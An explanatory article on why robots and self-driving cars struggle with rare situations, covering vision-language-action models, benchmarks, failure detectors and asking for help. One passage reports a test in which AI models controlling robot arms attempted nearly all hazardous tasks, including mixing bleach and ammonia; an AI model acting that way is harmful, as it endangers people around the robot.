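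Waymo updated its whole fleet in November 2025 and issued a recall for more than 3,000 vehicles in December. A year later, the American road safety regulator opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked. According to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, most of the known incidents happened after the date Waymo gave for completing the update. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. The company may have solved the problem by now, but its first attempt clearly didn't cover every version of the situation. A second federal agency began an investigation earlier in 2026, according to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*.

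Dark traffic lights caused a different kind of problem. In December 2025, a power cut put out the lights at many junctions in San Francisco, and some of Waymo's cars stopped and held up traffic. Waymo later said its cars were designed to treat a dark light as a four-way stop but sometimes requested confirmation from remote staff. With so many lights out, the requests piled up and the replies were slow.

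The calculation for unusual cups assumes that rare cases occur independently. But a power cut produces the same rare case at hundreds of junctions within minutes. Asking for help works well when one car has a problem now and then, but much less well when most of the fleet has it at once.

### The curse of rarity and simulated events

Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, argue that the long tail is so hard to deal with because the rarity of dangerous events combines with the very large number of ways driving situations can differ.

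Suppose one moment in 100,000 of the driving data shows a hazard, and each update to the network uses 1,000 moments. Then 99% of the updates contain no hazard, and most of the others contain only one among their 1,000 moments. If hazards can also vary in six ways, such as the weather and the road layout, with ten possibilities for each, there are a million versions of them. The few hazards in the data can cover only a tiny fraction of those versions.

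Liu and Feng see the same problem in medicine, where it is very hard to detect a rare disease without either missing cases or raising false alarms. Suppose one person in 10,000 has a disease, and a test is right for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people. Among a million people, it flags 99 of the 100 who are sick, but it also flags 9,999 who are healthy, so only about 1% of its alarms are right. If a hazard detector in a car had the same accuracy, and one moment in 100,000 contained a hazard, the car would brake unnecessarily about a thousand times for every real hazard.

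Simulation is the obvious remedy, because a program can put a hazard into half of the practice runs instead of one moment in 100,000. Engineers can still use the results to estimate safety on real roads. If a hazard appears 1,000 times as often in the simulator as in traffic, they count each simulated crash it causes as a thousandth of a crash. In February 2026, Waymo described a simulator based on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that generates interactive scenes. The simulator can produce events that Waymo's cars have rarely or never encountered, such as a tornado or an elephant in the road.

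A simulator helps only with events that someone specifies or a program finds, and it has to simulate them accurately enough that the right response also works on a real road. The school bus fault involved a less unusual event than meeting an elephant. To reproduce it, a tester would have had to place the car where its software would classify it as blocking the bus while the bus's lights were still flashing.

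## Does knowledge from text, images and video give robots common sense?

Even a large set of robot recordings contains few kinds of cup, but people have photographed, described and filmed cups of almost every kind, including many without handles. Vision-language-action models are meant to use that material. They start from a network already trained on text and pictures, so they don't have to learn what a cup is from the robot's recordings.

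### How a vision-language-action model is built

The starting point is a network that can answer questions about pictures. It cuts a picture into small patches and turns the patches and the words of the question into lists of numbers. Many layers combine these lists, and the network then gives a probability for each possible next word. Pretraining adjusts the network on a huge collection of pictures and text until its predictions are good. Recognising a cup and having learned that tea is often hot helps it predict a caption such as "steam rising from a cup of tea".

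A network like this can output the sentence "take the cup by its rim", but a robot arm needs movement commands. Google's RT-2 solved this in 2023 by treating movements as words. Understanding Robots' *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* describes it as the first vision-language-action model. Google divided each part of a command, such as how far to move sideways, into 256 steps. Suppose the gripper can move up to 5 cm left or right in one command. Each step is then about 0.4 mm wide, and a move of 1.2 cm to the right falls in step 158, counting from 0 at the far left. The network outputs "158" just as it would output a word. Google trained it on 130,000 robot demonstrations in this form.

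RT-2 could use what it had learned from the web to choose objects. For instance, it could pick out a rock when asked for something that could serve as a hammer. But its developers found that web data had not given it new kinds of movement. It could only apply the skills in its robot data to new objects and instructions. This is a serious limit in the cup example. A robot built this way might recognise a handleless cup, and even have learned from the web that people hold such cups by the rim, but be unable to grasp it there because its robot data included no rim grasps.

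RT-2 was also slow. The largest version had 55 billion parameters, ran on four AI chips outside the robot and gave one to three commands a second. A cup that slips out of the gripper falls about 54 cm in a third of a second, so even at three commands a second RT-2 could do little to stop the fall.

Later models are mostly smaller, and many have a separate action module. In π₀, from Physical Intelligence, a pretrained network processes the camera images and the instruction, and a smaller network uses its output to produce movements. The smaller network starts from random noise and refines it into a sequence of actions, much as a diffusion policy does. The whole model has 3.3 billion parameters and takes 73 milliseconds to produce one second of movement. These smaller models are faster but have less general knowledge. According to Understanding Robots, the small language models inside them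 are less robust and adaptable than the largest general models, which may have trillions of parameters.

### What words and pictures leave out

Text and pictures contain a lot about what cups are for and very little about how it feels to lift one. Fingers holding a paper cup gently look almost the same as fingers about to crush it. A caption may include the fact that someone picked up the cup, but not how hard they gripped it, when their fingers touched its wall, or how soon they tightened their grip when it began to slide.

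A simulated test from November 2026 shows that an AI model can know what a word means and still fail to act on it. Laurente-Ticong reports in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* that the testing firm Artificial Analysis had nine general AI models write code to control a humanoid robot. All nine could surely have explained in writing what "fragile" means, but in one experiment seven of them broke a dish at least once while moving it, even though they had been told it was fragile.

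Grasping was the main difficulty in the ten ordinary tasks too. Across 90 dishwasher trials, the models put only five dishes in the rack. But in every successful attempt to move a box to a shelf, the robot pressed the box between its palms instead of gripping it with its fingers. That is a sensible way to avoid a difficult grasp, like holding a cup by its body instead of its handle. The models had five practice runs at each task, so they may have found the method through trial and error.

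Robots can do some delicate work without feeling force. In late 2025, Physical Intelligence fine-tuned a model based on π₀.₆ to attempt household challenges devised by the roboticist Benjie Holson, such as washing a greasy pan. Holson had expected the hardest to take a year or more, but he told Scientific American that almost all the challenges were done within three months. The robots had no force sensors. Cameras can show a sponge bending or a cup starting to tilt, and demonstrations can teach a robot how to respond. But the knowledge came from robot data for each task, not from the web.

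### How robot training can erode what a model knows

Training a pretrained network on robot demonstrations changes the same weights that store its knowledge of language and objects. If the network can reproduce the demonstrated actions without using the fact that tea is hot, losing that fact does not increase the training loss.

A network with just two adjustable numbers, a and b, illustrates the problem. Suppose it answers questions correctly when a = 1 and moves the robot correctly when a + b = 3. After pretraining, a = 1 and b = 0, so its answers are right but its movements are wrong. Training on movements alone raises both numbers equally, because they contribute equally to the error, and stops at a = 2 and b = 1. The robot now moves correctly, but the answers are wrong because a is no longer 1. With a = 1 and b = 2, both the answers and the movements would have been correct, but nothing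 in the robot data favoured that solution.

By 2025, developers were using several remedies. The simplest is to freeze the pretrained part, which in this example means keeping a at 1 and changing only b. NVIDIA did this with the vision and language part of its robot model GR00T N1.5, which followed instructions much better than the previous version. But NVIDIA credits the improvement to better pretraining, an additional training objective and more varied data, so it is hard to tell how much freezing contributed. A frozen network also can't learn to recognize things that web pictures rarely show, such as a gripper's fingers a few millimetres from a cup.

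Another remedy is to keep training on questions and pictures alongside the robot data. The loss then covers both tasks, and only a = 1 and b = 2 gives zero error. π₀.₅ was trained on such a mixture, and it did much worse in unfamiliar homes when the data from other robots and the web was left out of training.

Physical Intelligence's "knowledge insulation", also from 2025, combines the two ideas. A newly added action module starts with random numbers, so its early errors are large and would disrupt the pretrained network. The method stops those errors from changing the pretrained network, which instead learns from the robot data by predicting movements as words, much as RT-2 did, while it continues to train on web data.

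Even if the robot keeps this knowledge, it may not use it. The policies tested on LIBERO often carried out the usual task for a scene regardless of the instruction. A network could have perfect knowledge of hot tea and still send the gripper to the handle because that is where it went in every demonstration.

### The case for learning from video

Video shows how things move. To predict the next second of a clip in which someone pushes a cup near its rim, a model has to represent in some form that the cup may tip over and spill. It can learn this without any record of motor commands. The model then needs robot data only to learn which commands produce the movements it can already predict.

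Video also shows more ways of holding a cup than most robot demonstrations do. People carry mugs by the handle, but they also stack them, wash them, and take two or three out of a cupboard by their rims. Training on kitchen videos would expose a model to those grips even if nobody had demonstrated them on the robot.

GR00T N1.5 gives some direct evidence. A video model generated clips of a robot doing something new, and a program estimated the movements that would have produced each clip. After training on 50 such examples of each action, the robot performed eight new actions with an average success rate of 47%, ranging from 15% for moving a computer mouse to 90% for pressing a button. That is a useful start, since nobody had recorded these actions on the robot, but the video model had to depict them accurately enough to copy. A generated clip in which fingers pass slightly through a cup's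 wall would teach a bad grasp.

The most persuasive comparison still comes from Figure's 30 homes, where preliminary training on human behaviour made a large difference. However, a robot can learn from video that the body of a mug is a good place to hold it, yet have fingers that don't open wide enough to do so.

### A brush, a banana and a dustpan

In August 2026 the robotics company Generalist AI presented a model that had learned mainly from physical activity. The company's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* describes more than eight months of training on recordings from homes, warehouses and factories. People made many of these recordings with hand-held grippers, which capture movements as well as video.

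GEN-1.5 can attempt a new task after one demonstration lasting 3 to 12 seconds. The demonstration is held in the model's 30-second memory, and the model's parameters don't change. On ten short tasks, such as opening zips and jars and taking money out of a wallet, its success rate averaged 59%. After ten training updates on five minutes of recordings per task (about 50 demonstrations), the average rose to 83%.

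The company also trained a version on five minutes of demonstrations of a person sweeping a block into a bowl with a brush. When given a banana, the robot used it to sweep the block, but when given a dustpan, it lifted the block with the dustpan and tipped it into the bowl.

The dustpan is better evidence of common sense than the banana. Sweeping with a banana takes nearly the same movement as sweeping with a brush, so the substitution is like replacing a white mug with a blue one. Using the dustpan required a different way of reaching the same goal, as when a person picks up a cup by the rim instead of the handle. Generalist AI searched descriptions of 1.9 million scenes from the pretraining data and found nothing closely similar. The search could have missed a recording whose description didn't mention the dustpan, but it seems unlikely that the robot just happened to copy a movement from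 its training data.

A bigger weakness is that the company shows the improvised behaviour in selected clips and doesn't say how often it failed. The 59% and 83% are averages for the ten tasks, not for unfamiliar tools. In an example closer to grasping a cup, after training to twist the lid off a jar, the model could also open cups and bottles it had not seen, which meant finding new places to hold them. This example also has no reported success rate.

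Generalist AI found that the model improvised more when it had fewer training updates on a task. Ten updates changed its parameters by less than 0.15%, leaving it very close to the pretrained model. This fits the account of erosion, since heavy training on brush demonstrations would presumably make the robot better with a brush but less likely to try something else with a dustpan. That could be acceptable for a company that wants its robot to succeed 99% of the time at one job, but it probably isn't for a household robot.

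Pete Florence, Generalist's chief executive, told Understanding Robots that people had worried all the generalisation in robot models came from the language model, with only a little robot skill added. He thinks GEN-1.5 shows that physical data can produce generalisation too. He may well be right, but the published tests don't compare GEN-1.5 with a version trained without language.

### A general model in an unfamiliar kitchen

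Another approach uses an unmodified general model to direct a robot. The idea goes back to Google's SayCan in 2022, in which a language model broke a job such as cleaning up a spill into steps and separate software carried them out.

*HomeBody* (Huh, Gu and colleagues, 2026) connects OpenAI's general model GPT-6 Astra to a Unitree G1 humanoid with five ready-made skills: walking to a place, picking something up, putting it down, opening a drawer, and taking something out of a drawer. Many humanoids have a vision-language-action model between the planner and the controller that keeps the robot balanced, but HomeBody does not. Astra chooses a skill and a target, and the skill's software calculates how the arm should move.

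The robot first explored a kitchen it had never been in, with Astra deciding where to look. Astra then used the camera images and laser measurements to build a three-dimensional model of the room, so the system had a record of where things were after they went out of view. The researchers demonstrated two tasks. In one, the robot gathered coffee bags on the kitchen island and threw away cartons of milk and juice that had gone off. In the other, a person said they had forgotten their medicine and asked the robot to get it. The medicine was out of sight, so the system searched its stored images, found the right drawer, and had the robot open it and hand over the medicine.

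Much of this would count as common sense under Levine's definition of a reasonable guess, because nobody had trained the robot on that kitchen or written out the steps. But the evidence comes from two tasks in one laboratory kitchen, with no published success rate for repeated attempts. Berliner Zeitung's *Dieser KI-Roboter räumt eine fremde Küche auf* adds that the robot stood still while Astra worked out the next step, that its finger motors overheated in long use, and that parts of the drawer video run at 14 times normal speed.

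Astra could probably recognise a handleless cup and direct the robot to pick it up. The grip would then depend on the picking skill. If that skill could only grip handles, Astra's knowledge about rims would be no use unless the system could pass it to the skill.

### How good is Astra at controlling a robot?

Astra can also control an arm more directly, by specifying where the gripper should go. RoboCurve, an organisation that tests AI models on real robots, gave it two robot arms and asked it to put a red block in a bowl. Berliner Zeitung reports that Astra succeeded in 19 of 20 attempts, compared with 8 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. The earlier Fable 5 succeeded in 5% of attempts. On a harder task, Astra succeeded in 2 of 20.

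Twenty attempts at each task are enough to show that Astra was much better at the first than the second, but too few to measure either success rate precisely: 19 successes are compatible with a true rate from about 76% to 99%, and 2 with a rate from about 3% to 30%. The improvement from one model to the next is more striking. In July 2026 Anthropic had tested general models on LIBERO, and the best succeeded 5.5% of the time when controlling the arm directly, against 86% for a specialised robot model. Anthropic found that general models mostly failed when they had to drive the joints themselves, but did better when they supervised a trained controller.

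A general model can also improvise. GEN-1.5, a specialised model, removed a piece of paper covering a bowl so that it could put a block inside. RoboCurve later found that Claude Opus 5 could do the same, but it took seven minutes, compared with about seven seconds for GEN-1.5.

Some of that slowness comes from the software around the model. RoboCurve kept the same model but let Astra set movement speeds and send several commands at once. Its success at standing three bottles upright rose from 5 of 10 attempts to 10 of 10, and the median time fell from 16.6 minutes to 4.

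RoboDojo, a set of 42 simulated tasks, also shows Astra's strengths and weaknesses. Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* reports that Astra did very well on tasks that depend on knowledge, such as arranging number tiles to make the largest possible number, but struggled with precise movements, such as putting tubes in a rack. The best specialised models had the opposite problem. Astra briefly had the highest average, but another model might have come first if RoboDojo had included a few more precision tasks.

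The PhAIL leaderboard tests a task closer to daily work, in which a real arm moves items from one bin to another, as in a warehouse. Arkhangelskiy (2026), in *PhAIL*, criticises the usual practice of running 25 or fewer trials and counting successes at a fixed time limit. Two robots might both finish 80% of their attempts within five minutes, though one usually takes ten seconds and the other four minutes. PhAIL therefore records the share of attempts that have succeeded by each point in time, and compares a model's output with a person's.

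Positronic Robotics' *Is Physical AI Ready?* reports that the first four models tested, including ones from Physical Intelligence and NVIDIA, had lower throughput and were less reliable than people, even after fine-tuning. All four were specialised robot models, not general ones like Astra.

### Gemini Robotics 2.5

Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5, from November 2026, combines two models. A general model interprets instructions and video and plans what to do, and a specialised vision-language-action model produces the movements. Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz* (2026) reports that DeepMind tested the system on more than 200 laboratory tasks, including serving food with tongs and tying a bow on a gift box. Its success rate was 30% to 100% higher than that of earlier versions, depending on the task.

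Those are relative gains, so a task that had worked 40% of the time would now work 52% to 80% of the time. The July version had left plenty of room for improvement. With one type of hand, it had picked objects up from a table 68.4% of the time and from the floor 45.7% of the time, according to Innovation Post's *Ecco Gemini Robotics 2*.

In two Mercedes-Benz factories, a humanoid using the new system took metal brackets out of bins of loose parts and arranged them in trays, with 96% success. This was better than any of the household results, but the robot's maker had trained the model further for several weeks, and the parts on a production line are much the same every day. If the 96% applies to each part, about two-thirds of ten-part trays would be entirely right.

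In UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils Gemini Robotics 2.5 for robots*, Kanishka Rao, one of DeepMind's robotics leaders, expects the last 4% to be difficult. Carolina Parada, another of its robotics leaders, says developers have to choose between the highest accuracy in particular situations and the ability to do many different things. The cup robot is an extreme case of choosing accuracy, because it is highly accurate only with handles.

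### Levine and Marcus on the handleless cup

Sergey Levine of Physical Intelligence expects common sense to come from prior knowledge and the ability to combine known skills in new ways. On this view, a robot could pick up a handleless cup without ever having lifted one, if it had learned from text and pictures that people hold cups by the rim and had practised pinching thin edges on other objects, such as bowls or boxes. He also thinks judgement, or choosing what to do, now limits robots more than movement does.

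Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of systems based only on neural networks, thinks that common sense needs explicit models of the world. Such a model would represent the cup's parts, their sizes and the cup's position, and the system could update the model and reason from it. For example, if the cup's wall is 4 mm thick and the gripper opens to 8 cm, the system could infer that the rim will fit between the fingers. Marcus has argued that large language models don't build such models reliably, even when they can state the relevant facts.

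Neither has made a prediction about this particular cup, but their positions suggest some.

| The robot | On Levine's view | On Marcus's view |
|---|---|---|
| Has learned only from mugs lifted by the handle | Fails, because it has no other skill to use | Fails, because it has no model of what makes a part graspable |
| Has broad knowledge and has pinched the edges of other objects | Should usually take the rim at the first attempt | May take the rim of an ordinary cup, but will be unreliable with stranger ones |
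| Has an explicit model of the cup and its own gripper | Should succeed, but didn't necessarily need the model | Should work out that the rim will fit, even on a strange cup |

They therefore agree about the robot in the cup example. They disagree about the second row, where the dustpan example favours Levine. GEN-1.5 changed its method without a hand-built model of dustpans, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that designers must supply one. But a few clips can't establish reliability, which is what Marcus doubts. The gap between robot models and people on PhAIL is consistent with his doubt, but it doesn't show whether missing world models are the cause, because clumsy fingers could also produce such a gap.

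Marcus can point to HomeBody as support, since its record of the kitchen is an explicit model. Huh and colleagues did not report results for a version without this record, so it's unclear how much it helped. But Astra, a neural network, built the model itself, which is awkward for a strict version of his position. It did something similar in ARC-AGI-3, a test made up of unfamiliar games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* found that Astra wrote down how each game worked as logical rules, in its own shorthand. Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels.

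So Marcus may be right that explicit models help but wrong about how machines will get them. But the games are on a screen, and a rule such as "this tile opens that door" is much easier to state exactly than how a wet cup will slide. A fair test would give one robot the same series of increasingly odd cups with and without an explicit model of their shapes. Equal performance would favor Levine's account, while much worse performance without the model on only the oddest cups would favor Marcus's.

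Levine's claim about judgement is true of only some robots. It fits the specialised models on RoboDojo, which could place a tube but not order the number tiles. It doesn't fit Astra, which had the reverse problem, or the simulated humanoids that reached the dishwasher but couldn't put the dishes in. Levine's co-founder, Karol Hausman, said in Understanding AI's *Why humanoid robots won’t catch up to human workers any time soon* (2026) that something as simple as picking up a Coke can is very difficult.

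Astra's judgement isn't dependable either when it controls a robot. In September 2026, RoboCurve asked three models to carry out hazardous tasks with a pair of robot arms, including pouring containers labelled bleach and ammonia into the same cup. Tom's Hardware's *AI-controlled robot arms attempted harmful tasks 97% of the time* reports that Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 attempted 158 of 160 trials, excluding a task with a doll. Both models had almost certainly learned that mixing bleach and ammonia is dangerous, since this is common knowledge on the web.

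## What can a robot do when it meets an object it does not know?

Even a robot with broad knowledge will sometimes reach for the wrong part of a cup. The mistake matters less if the robot can detect it, get help from a person or try another grip.

### Scoring how unfamiliar a scene is

A policy trained by imitation outputs a movement for every image, so any warning has to come from a separate check, called a failure detector. One kind scores how far the current scene is from the scenes in successful recordings. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) compares several such scores. The simplest sorts the training scenes into 64 clusters and measures the distance from a new scene to the nearest cluster's centre.

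Another score uses two networks. The first has fixed random weights, so its outputs are arbitrary numbers. The second is trained to reproduce those numbers, but only on successful demonstrations. The two outputs nearly match for a familiar mug but differ for an unfamiliar object, because the second network wasn't trained on anything like it. The size of the difference is the score.

The detector also needs a threshold. Xu and colleagues used scores from successful runs to set one for each moment of the task, so that about 95% of such runs should stay below it throughout. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of failures caught and the share of successes left alone, so guessing gives 50%. The best results for each test averaged about 76% in simulation and 74% on real robots. Choosing the best results afterwards somewhat overstates the detector's accuracy.

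An unfamiliar scene doesn't always lead to failure. When a real robot had to fold a crumpled towel next to a spatula it had never seen, or wipe up a spill with a green towel instead of a white or grey one, some of the detectors flagged nearly every run, including successful ones. Such a detector might flag a blue mug as readily as a cup without a handle.

The robot can also make the opposite mistake. Xu and colleagues found that the learned scores sometimes depended more on simple facts, such as whether the gripper was open, than on the camera images. A handleless cup could then get a normal score until the fingers had closed without gripping anything.

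### Disagreement and confident errors

A detector can also sample several movements from the policy for the same image and measure how much they differ. If three proposals for a mug are 38, 40 and 42 degrees, their standard deviation is 2 degrees. Proposals of −60, 10 and 80 degrees for a strange cup would have a standard deviation of 70 degrees, which is a good reason for the robot to stop.

But the proposals can agree and still all be wrong. When He and colleagues replaced a camera image with a picture of a cat, their small diffusion policy repeated a movement from its training data. A policy that mistakes a cup's shadow for a handle might propose angles of 39, 40 and 41 degrees and send the gripper to the shadow every time.

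A related check compares successive plans. Policies often plan several movements ahead, so each new plan overlaps with the last one, and a sudden change in the overlapping part suggests trouble. Agia (2026), in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, reports that this caught 99% of erratic failures in diffusion policies. To catch robots that move smoothly but make no progress, Agia's system, Sentinel, adds a general vision-language model that checks a video of the robot. Together the two checks caught every failure, with false alarms in 13% of successful runs. The vision-language models raised many more false alarms when given a single picture instead of a video. For example, one classified a robot closing a box as having failed because the lids weren't folded yet.

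Disagreement between a robot's plans predicts failure much better for some policies than for others. In *SAFE*, Gu, Ju and colleagues (2025) measured how often a detector gave a randomly chosen failure a higher score than a randomly chosen success, so 50% is chance. On tasks left out of the detectors' training, comparing successive plans scored 85% for one version of π₀ and 48% for another, but they drew only 10 samples at a time, while the original method used 256. For OpenVLA, a score based on the probabilities it gave its own movements reached 54%. *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) notes that a network's confidence is especially unreliable when its tasks differ from those in training.

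### Looking inside the policy

SAFE is a small network that reads the policy's internal numbers and learns from successful and failed runs. It averaged 78% on new simulated tasks. In some of those runs, the policy missed the object but still made the motions of placing it, and SAFE raised an alarm. On new tasks with a real robot, no detector that Gu and colleagues tried scored above 64%. They suggest that the real tasks were more varied, so their failures had less in common.

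A newer detector called MIND did better in simulation, where it caught 99% of π₀.₅'s failures and gave false alarms in 3% of successful runs. In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026) separated π₀.₅'s internal numbers into features that people can name, such as "gripper about to close" and "gripper near the bowl". If the first is active and the second isn't, the robot is probably about to close its gripper too early.

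On a real robot, the best version of MIND caught 8 of 11 failures in a task with a pot and a stove. When the robot had to stack two cups inside a third, MIND caught every failure with the second cup but none with the first, because the first-cup attempts ended before the robot reached any state MIND had learned to recognise. An operator also stopped each failing attempt after about two seconds, which left little to detect. Still, a robot that fails at its first grasp of a strange cup would probably not have reached a state that MIND recognises either.

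### When to ask a person

A robot that asks about every cup is not much help. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) describes KnowNo, a system that decides when a question is worth asking. In the paper's main example, someone tells a robot to put the bowl in the microwave when a plastic bowl and a metal one are on the counter.

A language model suggests several next steps, and KnowNo adds "an option not listed here". The model then gives each option a confidence. KnowNo uses these numbers in conformal prediction, a statistical method that keeps a set of options large enough to contain the right one at a chosen rate. For a cup with three options (handle, rim and body) and a target of 90%, it would work like this:

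1. Collect 400 past cases in which a person has marked the right option, and note the model's confidence in that option each time.
2. Sort the 400 numbers from lowest to highest and use the 40th as the threshold. Suppose it is 0.15.
3. For a new cup, keep every option with a confidence of at least 0.15.
4. If exactly one option remains, the robot goes ahead. Otherwise it asks.

If the new case comes from the same source as the old ones, the confidence in its right option is equally likely to fall in any of 401 places among the 400 sorted numbers. Only 40 of those places are below the threshold, so the method keeps the right option at least 361 times in 401, or just over 90% of the time. This rate holds even if the model's confidences are poor, although the robot will then ask for help more often. Ren and colleagues use a slightly stricter threshold to be 99% sure that a particular set of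 400 cases gives the promised rate.

These invented confidences show what the robot would do:

| Cup | Handle | Rim | Body | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mug standing free | 0.88 | 0.07 | 0.05 | Takes the handle |
| Mug with its handle near a wall | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.10 | Asks "handle or rim?" |
| Cup without a handle | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.40 | Asks "rim or body?" |
| Cup without a handle, but with a shadow like one | 0.91 | 0.05 | 0.04 | Closes on air |

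In tests, KnowNo needed 10% to 24% less human help than other methods. The 90% is a success rate only if the person answers correctly and the robot can carry out the answer. A robot that has never learned to grasp a cup by the rim gains little from being told "the rim", so someone may have to steer the arm.

### Why an unfamiliar cup strains the guarantee

Like the guarantee for the rim-grasping policy, the 90% figure holds only if new cases resemble the old ones. If all 400 of the old cases were mugs with handles, the robot can make the confident mistake in the last row of the table as often as the model misreads cups without handles.

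Adding a few handleless cups to the 400 wouldn't ensure that the robot handles such cups correctly, because the guarantee is an average over all cases. If one cup in 50 has no handle, the robot could be wrong about all of those cups and still meet the 90% target. *INSIGHT* (2025), which studies when a vision-language-action model should ask for help, also treats the guarantee as formally valid only when the calibration and test cases come from the same distribution, and tests unfamiliar objects separately.

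Failure detectors have the same difficulty with their thresholds. In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) set a detector modelled on SAFE to give false alarms in 5% of successful runs. On tasks they had held back, it gave false alarms in 26.5% of successful runs.

One remedy is to include changed scenes when training the detector and setting its threshold. In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) added clutter, new objects and reworded instructions. They scored the detector by F1, which combines the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that were right. On a real robot, F1 rose from 0.75 to 0.81 with one policy and from 0.41 to 0.54 with another. But the second policy failed so often that predicting failure every time would have scored 0.73. The changes have to resemble what the robot will meet later, so more clutter around ordinary mugs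 would probably do little to help the detector with a cup that has no handle.

Sometimes all the movements the policy proposes are bad, for example when they all lead to a handle that isn't there. *BOKBO (Best of K Bad Options)* (2026) gives the robot a calibrated way to do nothing in such cases. The method stayed within its 5% risk limit in 86% of repeated splits of the data, but it has not yet run on a real robot.

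### Trying another grip

A missed grasp can be easy to detect. If a cup's wall is 4 mm thick, the fingers should stop 4 mm apart, so fingers that close completely have missed it. The robot can then open its gripper and try again.

Praxis-1, a robot model from November 2026, completed the task in 66% of episodes in which an object had slipped. This ability to recover is useful, but it is far from the quick correction by touch that people make without thinking. Recovering from a slip is also easier than grasping an unknown cup, because the robot had already found a grip that nearly worked.

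Repeating an attempt helps only if the next one has a real chance of success. If each attempt to grasp a slippery mug has a 60% chance of success, regardless of what happened before, at least one of three attempts will succeed 1 − 0.4³ ≈ 94% of the time. But a robot that can only reach for handles will fail every time on a cup without one. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) describes policies that retry an action in an endless loop or fall back on "default" movements unrelated to the scene.

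Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues measured how much it helps a robot to back away and try again. They saved the state of a simulated robot at many points during each failed run and restarted it from there. In one set of 66 failures, 14 contained a point from which continuing would probably have worked. When the robot instead paused, let go of anything it was holding, backed away and restarted the policy, the number of recoverable failures rose to 33. The retreat made no difference to the number with another policy, and with a deliberately weakened one it reduced the number from 51 of 87 to 41. Backing away therefore isn't a safe default. For the cup, it would help only if the robot then tried to grasp a different part. A grasp planner such as AnyGrasp could suggest other grasps, and the robot could exclude those that had already failed.

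A second attempt can succeed physically and still be wrong. In Automated's *Sergey Levine on Why Real-World Data Will Define Physical AI* (2026), Levine describes a robot that washed a plate, dropped it on the floor, picked it up and put it away without washing it again.

### Learning from its own attempts

A robot can learn from its attempts to grasp an unfamiliar cup, which should make the next one easier. In 2025, Physical Intelligence trained its model π*₀.₆ on demonstrations, corrections from people who took over when the robot made mistakes, and the robot's own successes and failures. The company reasoned that robots trained only by imitation are prone to compounding errors.

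It is hard to tell which movements in a long attempt were good. π*₀.₆ uses a second network that estimates how many steps remain in the task. Suppose the estimate is 50 and the robot then takes 10 steps. With ordinary progress, the estimate should now be 40. If the estimate is 30, those steps were better than expected and get the label "good". If the gripper has closed on air and the estimate is 60, they get the label "bad". The policy learns from both good and bad steps, with their labels, and when the robot is in use, the policy always receives the label "good".

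On some of the hardest tasks, such as making espresso, this more than doubled the number completed per hour and at least halved the failure rate. The company's videos show robots working for hours without interruption, including on boxes for a chocolate factory. These results are impressive for repeated work, but they are weaker evidence that robots can handle unfamiliar objects, because the robots were practising the tasks on which they improved.

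To learn from practice, a robot also has to succeed occasionally. Suppose a robot that always goes for the handle pinches the rim once in 200 random variations, and each attempt takes 30 seconds. It would need an average of 100 minutes to get its first good example. A person who took over the arm could provide one in a few seconds. Levine told Automated that his company also uses spoken corrections, and that the most useful jobs are ones a robot can already do fairly well but sometimes gets wrong.

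A 2026 successor, π₀.₇, put several of these skills into one model. According to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*, it matched the separately trained versions of π*₀.₆ at folding laundry, making espresso and building boxes. It failed to load a sweet potato into an air fryer by itself but succeeded when a person told it what to do step by step, and Physical Intelligence can use these coached attempts as training data. How new the task was is debatable, because the training data included a different robot putting a bottle into an air fryer. Still, telling a robot to take a handleless cup by the rim takes much less effort than giving it fifty demonstrations, provided it has pinched the edge of something before.

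### When a second attempt is affordable

When an empty, sturdy cup is in the middle of a table, a failed grasp wastes only a few seconds, and the robot may as well try again. Stopping early when an attempt looks likely to fail may not even be worthwhile. In one of Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues' simulated tests, about 14 attempts in 100 failed. They gave resetting the scene a penalty of 1, and on that scale a failed attempt wasted time worth about 0.23. A detector that stopped all 14 immediately would therefore save about 3.2. Each false alarm would add about 1.24, because the robot has to reset the scene and start another attempt, which may fail. Two or three false alarms among the 86 good attempts, or about 3%, would be enough to cancel the savings.

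Real detectors did worse than that. One caught 88% of the failures, but usually more than halfway through the time allowed, and it raised false alarms in 7% of successful attempts. In the two main tests, Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues found no detector that clearly incurred a lower penalty than never intervening.

That calculation includes only lost time, however, and the result changes when a failure does damage. If each failure also did damage equivalent to five resets, and the alarm always came early enough to prevent it, the alarm would be worth using even with false alarms in roughly 40% of good attempts. The simulation that Laurente-Ticong describes includes broken dishes, which a second attempt can't mend.

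If an unfamiliar cup holds boiling tea, a slip may scald someone before the robot can react. The robot should ask before it touches the cup if more than one grip seems possible. It can also make the first attempt less risky by moving slowly, keeping away from people and lifting the cup a centimetre to test the grip before carrying it.

A self-driving car in traffic has even less opportunity to test an action before committing to it. At 50 km/h it travels about 14 metres a second, and it can't undo driving past a stopped school bus. It has to slow down while the situation is still unclear, but waiting for a person's answer can hold up traffic, as happened with Waymo's cars during the San Francisco power cut.
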